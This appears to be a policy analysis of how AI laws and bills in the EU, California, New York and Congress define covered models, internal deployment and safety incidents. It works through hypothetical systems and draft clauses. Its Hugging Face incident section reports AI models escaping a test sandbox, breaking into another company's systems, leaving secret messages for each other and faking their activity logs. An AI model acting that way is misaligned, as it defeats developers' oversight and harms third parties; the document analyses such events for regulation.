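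The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exemption probably doesn't cover F, because the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations, and F is presumably above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. Two other limits matter more. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company could argue that F is still at that stage. The rule also covers a company's own use only if it takes place in the EU, so a developer whose staff use F only in San Francisco may have no duties under it. No court has settled these questions.

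Even if the Act covers F, EU regulators would learn less about it than about a released model. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, a detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the provider places the model on the market.

Kwon and Casper also examine a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It defines "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying noncompliant systems would never affect F. Officials could demand F's code, training data and weights, but only if they knew F existed. Congress has passed neither this bill nor the newer FRONTIER Act.

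| Law or bill | Event that triggers release duties | Duties while only staff use F |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the market, including through a system put into service | Probably the full duties for models with systemic risk, if staff use F in the EU for more than research |
| California SB 53 | Making F available to a third party, other than mainly for development or testing | Safety framework, confidential risk summaries, incident reports |
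| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, plus registration |
| Federal AIREA (bill) | Releasing F outside the developer's custody | Handing over materials on request |

The table assumes that F's developer is large enough for the stricter state duties.

California and New York do not define "extensively". Suppose ten researchers try F in January, 200 engineers write code with it in March, and by May it checks every change to the company's software. The use is plainly extensive by May, but nobody could name the day it became so. F may also change between reports. If the developer fine-tunes it every day on internal code, each update can look immaterial even though the March model is much more capable than the one the company assessed in January.

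The line between research and deployment is hard to draw well. A law that treated every internal experiment as deployment would make researchers complete paperwork before they knew whether an idea worked. But if the law exempted everything a developer called research, F could run much of the company while remaining exempt.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities but, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, had not told them to target Hugging Face.

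OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, both because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On 10 August a Cal OES official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

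### Was it a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. The statute's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has four parts, and an event needs to meet only one. Three of them require actual harm:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face incident.
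- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." The models' conduct resembles two of the statute's examples of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. But the harm must also exceed the statute's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage, and no public account suggests losses of that size.
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." OpenAI lost control of its models, but again there was no reported injury.

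The fourth part requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The incident shows evidence of deception. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate it, and they published their findings in late August. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. A model that fakes its own logs seems to be deceiving whoever monitors it.

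The exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggested. The statute exempts only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that the deception arose in the context of the test, because a model told to hack with its safeguards reduced will naturally try to defeat monitoring too. That reply would be convincing if the statute exempted everything a model does during a safety test, rather than only what the test was designed to elicit.

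The last condition is harder to meet. Someone arguing for a report could say that a billion-dollar attack is more likely when models can coordinate an attack on a real company while hiding their actions from their developer. OpenAI could answer that the models lacked the safeguards of its released products and did limited damage. The statute doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk or a way to measure it.

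If the models were above the compute threshold, KQED's conclusion is therefore sound for the first three parts of the definition but uncertain for the fourth. KQED wrote in July, before METR and Redwood published the evidence of faked logs. Cal OES also gave legislators its view before that evidence was published. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

A better-suited rule in the EU's code of practice requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, including before release, even if no one is injured.

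### California's response

Legislators added the requirement of actual harm late in the process. According to the California Assembly analysis from September 2025, they addressed the opposition's concerns in part by limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Without that change, the loss-of-control category might have covered the Hugging Face incident.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, argued that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. Kyla Guru of Anthropic raised the compute threshold as a further problem. She told legislators that a non-frontier model had been involved in a similar incident at her company, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Changing the definition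 of an incident would not require companies to report such a case, because SB 53 only encourages reports about models below the threshold.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. By September he was more critical of the compromise, telling Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, called the hack the first very big example of an AI model escaping and harming a third party. He argued that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and required companies to guard against loss of control. An audit might have found weaknesses before the incident, while a reporting duty applies only after one occurs.

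OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 53, but on 21 August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal would extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

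Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring an injury. It would not clearly cover a model that deleted another company's data without exposing any of it, or one that escaped its test environment but stayed inside OpenAI's network.

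The proposal could also favour OpenAI. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that monitoring during development would cost smaller developers proportionately more and create a "moat" around established ones. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that OpenAI made a similar argument about small companies when it opposed state rules in 2025. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers.

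California does not appear to have amended the definition by early December. In late October, its lawmakers were still questioning AI executives and calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needed to ensure.

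Governor Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. But the technology department's yearly recommendations need only cover which models and developers are in scope, not what counts as a critical safety incident. By January 2027, Cal OES must send legislators the first of its anonymised yearly reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If Cal OES keeps to the view it gave in August, that report will not include the Hugging Face incident.

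### Would a broader definition produce too many reports?

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every security breach. Developers run tests to make models misbehave, so it is ordinary for a model to try to break into a simulated bank during a hacking test. A regulator who received thousands of these results might miss the report of an attack on a real bank.

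After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. If, for example, 1% of the logs contained an attempt to get around a restriction, a rule that counted every attempt would have produced about 1,410 reports, and the three intrusions would have been about 0.2% of them.

The word "could" in OpenAI's proposed wording may create this problem. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has shown that it could break into the real one. Unless the law distinguished real targets from simulated ones, most successful hacking tests might count as potential serious incidents.

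Broad reporting duties might also discourage testing. A company that had to notify the state of every alarming result might run fewer difficult tests and so know less about its models. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the lesson of the incident was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing".

These are good reasons not to count every bad test result, but they don't justify leaving out an intrusion into another company's systems. Anthropic's search found only three such cases, which a state office could easily handle. Guru also told legislators that Anthropic had searched its logs because OpenAI had published what happened, so one developer's disclosure helped another find incidents it had missed.

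SB 53 already protects some of the companies' interests. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other authorities, according to Counsel Stack. A company could therefore report an intrusion without telling its competitors how its tests work. But other developers might not learn from a confidential report the way Anthropic learned from OpenAI's public one.

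### OpenAI's staged review

While California considered its law, OpenAI changed its own rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

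*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. Training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before and during internal deployment, the company tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

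This policy suits system F better than SB 53's wording does, because F would need a review before ordinary staff use, whether or not that use was "extensive". But OpenAI still has to decide when research ends. If a researcher studying F also asks it to write code for another project, the company could call this either research or internal deployment.

The reviews alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during testing, before the pre-release model reached the next stage. The research controls are more relevant, especially the ban on internet access and the automatic stop.

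The policy's legal force is also uncertain. OpenAI's SB 53 framework, published in May, covers released models but only some internal ones. Unless OpenAI adds the November reviews to that framework, California probably couldn't fine it just for skipping one. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California could therefore penalise OpenAI for claiming to carry out reviews it knew it was skipping, but OpenAI could lawfully announce that it had dropped them.

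## How could definitions miss fewer risky systems?

OpenAI's staged review covers system F only while OpenAI keeps the policy. Legislators would have to base duties on something other than release to cover F by law, and count something other than a distilled model's own training compute to cover that model. Each of the main proposals would cover some of the six test systems, but most would also cover software that nobody has a reason to regulate.

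### Test what the model can do

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed defining frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. Congress would tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. CAISI might, for example, choose tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, set the score at which a model counts as a frontier model, and replace the tests as models improve.

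This definition would cover F if it scored highly enough, even if no one outside the company could use it. It could also cover D, which every American compute threshold misses. It would not cover A, B, C or a huge model that performed badly. It might cover some harmless models, such as a university's chatbot that answers virology questions well only because it was trained on standard textbooks.

The main difficulty with capability definitions is that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that they therefore work poorly for duties that apply during training. A model's test scores also depend on its scaffold, so a legal threshold of 60% on CORE-Bench would have covered Claude Opus 4.5 with one scaffold but not with another.

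A capability test can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if dangerous properties trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them. CAISI could run the tests itself, but it would need to know which models to test. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. The compute threshold would have to be low for D to be tested. At the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, CAISI would have had at least 201 models to test by July 2025.

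President Biden's 2023 order shows how hard it is to avoid using a numerical threshold. It defined the models of concern partly by their ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks or evading human control. But its reporting requirements relied on the threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could write more detailed technical conditions.

The Trump administration's testing scheme raises a different objection, that companies may not know what the experts have decided. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for frontier models (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and classified benchmarks (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI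 models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework among the things the public did not know. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". There is good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a published recipe for a pathogen test could help people who want to cause harm, but that reason doesn't apply to the rule that determines who has to take the test.

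### Regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base duties on the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

They argue partly that training compute is getting harder to define. If a developer uses one model to write training text for another, a law has to specify whether the compute used to write that text counts. It also has to specify how to count failed runs that engineers restart and models that keep learning after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some common counting rules, such as ignoring discarded branches of development, could leave out substantial parts of the work. A spending test avoids most of these questions.

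A company-wide duty also covers risks that no single model creates. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Neither is especially worrying alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. The duty would cover this combination, as well as F, careless handling of secret algorithms, and sabotage of safety systems by employees.

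The developer would report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or using, so nobody would have to decide whether an update had produced a new model. Between reports, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to lead to a "substantial capability gain". That phrase leaves about as much to the developer's judgment as SB 53's "substantially modified".

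The $1 billion figure is high. Of the four imaginary companies in the earlier comparison of the state and federal tests, only the technology giant would be covered if each spent evenly over three years. The start-up with $2 billion of AI spending would average about $670 million a year, and the growing lab $500 million. But the start-up would be covered if it spent $1.1 billion in one year, even with no sales, whereas SB 53 would not count it as a large developer.

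Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that any attempt to do this would be obvious. They are less confident about small developers with dangerous models. They accept that their approach would not be enough if such models became common, and admit they have no "very good answer" for the rest. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar objection to company-size tests, and Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute for now.

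The company that fine-tuned D probably spends far too little to be covered. E's maker might spend a lot on writing scaffolds, but the sample clause counts only work intended to develop or train advanced models. Meanwhile, a covered developer would have to consider its small translation model when compiling its regular report, though that might take only a line.

California will have to decide how far to move in this direction. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, says that deciding which companies SB 53 should cover is one of the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

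### Regulate the effect on people

A rule could instead apply to any software that affects whether someone gets a job, a loan or a benefit. It would cover A, B and C without anyone having to decide whether logistic regression infers. It would also have covered Robodebt. The Australian inquiry's proposals on automated decisions are a step toward such a rule.

Definitions that don't depend on technology also impose duties on many more organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill was not fully independent of technology, since it applied only to AI, but it defined a decision so broadly that the term could include small steps towards a final one. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The same might have applied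 to a manager who asked a chatbot to help draft the job description. A court could well have rejected these readings, but a cautious company would still have had to pay for legal advice.

Drafters can avoid such results by covering only software that significantly affects the outcome. They then face New York's problem of specifying how much influence C must have over a recruiter to be covered.

Rules about effects also deal poorly with F. As Ball and Ramakrishnan note, if training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, the people using it can do little to detect or fix the problem. Whether such rules cover E depends on which effects the law lists. A law about decisions on jobs and loans would not cover an agent that can shut down a hospital's servers, but a law that also listed interruptions to essential services would.

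The Center for Data Innovation wants frontier laws to deal with catastrophes and separate laws, such as Colorado's and Illinois's, to deal with discrimination and similar harms. This seems sensible, since there is no reason to expect a test that picks out F to pick out A as well.

### Define broadly and record each exemption

Another approach is to start with a definition that covers all six systems, list the exemptions, and require organisations to record why they used one. The EU does something similar by requiring providers to register a listed system even when they claim it is not high-risk.

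Arnold and Bernardo set out the choices in designing an exemption, though they don't propose a record for every system. The law has to specify what evidence an organisation needs, whether the organisation, an outside certifier or a regulator decides, and how long the exemption lasts. For example, some duties might stop applying to a model after months of use in which it had not materially contributed to the risk the law targets.

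For E, the record might state that the agent works only on test copies of software, and the exemption would end if someone gave the agent access to live servers. D could have an open-source exemption, which a regulator could withdraw by showing that open-source models materially increased a particular risk. Arnold and Bernardo suggest this heavier burden of proof because they think current open-source systems do far more good than harm.

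If the list exempts simple calculations, it could miss a system like Robodebt, whose central step was a division. Requiring a written reason would at least have made an official explain why that division was lawful, despite the government lawyers' warning. The official might have signed anyway, but an auditor or a journalist could later have found the document.

If each record takes half an hour to write, a department with 2,000 spreadsheets and small programs will need 1,000 hours, mostly for spam filters and holiday calendars. People who have to write that many explanations will start copying them. Three agencies that withdrew systems from California's inventory explained why in almost identical sentences. Records are more useful if they have to contain facts, such as what the software produces and who sees it, and if somebody outside the organisation reads a sample of them.

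### Revise the definition on a schedule

Definitions based on numbers go out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. The Institute for Law & AI says the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

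Under SB 53, California's technology department reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, but only the legislature can change them. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

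No available measure does well on all three criteria. Compute is hard for outsiders to check, and capability tests come too late. A developer knows roughly in advance how much it will spend, and an accountant can check the amount, but somebody has to decide which salaries count as AI research.

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, but in April it had still not committed to doing so. A regulator with the power to revise a threshold may therefore leave it alone. California's department, by contrast, has to publish a recommendation every year. A law could combine the two approaches by giving an agency the power to change the threshold and a yearly deadline.

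ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law would need an agency with such a power. California passes hundreds of substantive laws a year and can probably amend SB 53, but Congress can take years to make a change that everyone agrees on. Agencies can be slow too, because the usual process of proposing a federal rule, taking comments and publishing the final version takes several months to several years. If compute for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 25-fold during a two-year process.

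Federal courts may also reject an agency's definition. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. They lost because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Congress can still let an agency define "frontier model", but the Institute for Law & AI advises Congress to do so explicitly.

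Companies worry that an agency with the power to add models to a law's coverage will keep extending the law. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause, which might let the agency add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. Predictable review dates would help companies plan.

Revising the compute threshold would not help with A, B, C or E, because what makes them risky can't be measured in compute. The original version of D took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the EU could cover it by lowering its threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That would also cover many older models that are weaker than D but took as much compute to train.

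### Check the organisation's own answer

Most of these proposals still let an organisation decide whether its own system meets the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors who can see non-public information and examine the whole company instead of one system. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. An auditor with that access could discover that staff were using F extensively, which other outsiders cannot see.

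Legislators have been cautious about compulsory audits. An earlier version of SB 53 required them from 2030, but its authors dropped the requirement in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly. In 2026 the state's legislators approved and sent to Governor Newsom a voluntary scheme in which independent bodies would examine claims about AI safety (Telecompaper, *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*). A company that thinks the law doesn't apply to it is unlikely to join a voluntary scheme.

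An audit that starts from a list of covered companies has the same weakness, as did New York City's review of employers and California's review of agencies. To find wrong answers of "no", somebody has to check some of the organisations that gave that answer, though not necessarily all of them. If a tenth of the 165 California agencies that reported nothing had left out a high-risk system, a thorough review of 20 chosen at random would have had about an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20).

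Such reviews cost money, and most of the organisations would have nothing to report. The reviews also can't correct the definition, so an inspector who looked closely at A in Europe would probably confirm that the AI Act leaves it out.

### The six systems under each proposal

| Proposal | Brings in | Leaves out | Harmless systems it may bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | F and D, if they score highly; E, if the tests include its scaffold | A, B, C and huge models that perform badly | A university chatbot that knows textbook virology |
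| Company spending | F and its developer's other models | A, B and C at ordinary employers and lenders; probably D and E | A large developer's translation model |
| Effect on people | A, B and C; D and E in some uses | F, unless staff use it for such decisions | Software that places job advertisements |
| Broad definition with recorded exemptions | All six at first | Whatever qualifies for an exemption | Spam filters and calendars, which need a record |
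| Scheduled revision | D's original version, if the threshold falls far enough | A, B, C and E; weaker models, if the threshold rises | Older models trained with as much compute as D |
| Outside checks | Any system that its owner wrongly left out | Anything outside the definition | None, though inspectors visit organisations with nothing to report |

### The case for narrow definitions

People who prefer narrow definitions can accept everything in this table and still think most of the additions are a mistake, because legal uncertainty is expensive. A company that can't tell whether a law applies may pay for compliance work that the law doesn't require, or break the law by accident and face a penalty. A start-up can compare its training run with a threshold of 10^26 operations in a minute, but it might need weeks of legal advice to decide whether its product "materially influences" a decision.

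Regulators also have limited staff. New York City's department missed most of the possible violations that the state's auditors found at the same companies. A broader definition would have given the same officials more employers to examine without making them better at finding violations. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about frontier AI, where few officials have the technical knowledge to question a developer. If those officials have to read reports on 200 ordinary models, they will have less time for the two risky ones.

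Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. The California Assembly committee first added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also argues for focusing on the highest-consequence risks without unnecessary barriers for start-ups, researchers and companies that build on frontier models. OpenAI sells its models to such companies, so it has an interest in keeping their duties few, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Broad rules on the use of AI can slow large firms too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect senior managers to take over decisions about AI if every use needs an assessment, even though new general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when many people can experiment with them.

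Finally, other laws already cover much of what a narrow AI law leaves out. Bank examiners can inspect B. If E writes software for an insulin pump, the manufacturer must comply with medical device law. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot.

These arguments are strongest against expensive duties. An annual audit could ruin a ten-person company, so a legislature should be fairly sure of the danger before requiring one. The arguments are weaker against requiring a notice to job applicants or an entry in a register, which cost little and help officials learn what a narrow law misses. Existing law is also a weaker substitute when it helps only after the harm is done, as it did for people who received Robodebt demands. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using several definitions within one law, so that smaller organisations have to report some facts without carrying out the same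 evaluations as large ones.

### One clause, three drafts

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to fix a definition by adding conditions. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models likely to perform as well as a model of that size did in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the performance test kept the bill from missing capable models that needed little compute, while the cost requirement kept it from covering models that had become cheap to train.

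A short clause on incidents like the one at Hugging Face runs into both problems:

> **Draft 1.** A developer must report any intrusion by its covered model into another organisation's computers. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

This is easy to apply, and it covers F. It misses a small company's model that was distilled from F and hacks nearly as well. The first revision adds a capability test:

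Draft 2 defines a covered model as one that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or that reaches the score for dangerous hacking ability set by the national testing body.

The clause now covers the distilled model, but it also covers a university's copy of D that reaches the score and that students use to attack simulated networks. The university might not know that it has a duty until it runs the test, and it has no obligation to run it. As small models improve, thousands of hobbyists could be in the same position. The second revision protects them with a spending condition:

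> **Draft 3.** A covered model is one that meets either test in Draft 2 and whose developer spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the previous year.

| Model or product | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, from a developer that spends $20 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small company's model, distilled from F | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| University's copy of D | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
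| E, built on a supplier's model that meets neither test | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending condition excludes both the distilled model and the university's copy, because neither owner spends much. To separate the two, drafters would need to add a condition about what each model can reach, such as whether it has access to the internet. They would then have to define access, and the university's copy would come back into scope once a student connected it to the internet.

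It may be better to keep Draft 2 for the reporting duty and use Draft 3 only for something expensive, such as a yearly audit. The university would then have to report a real intrusion, which should be rare, and would never need to hire an auditor. E would still fall outside both drafts, because they test the supplier's model without the tools and passwords that E's maker adds.
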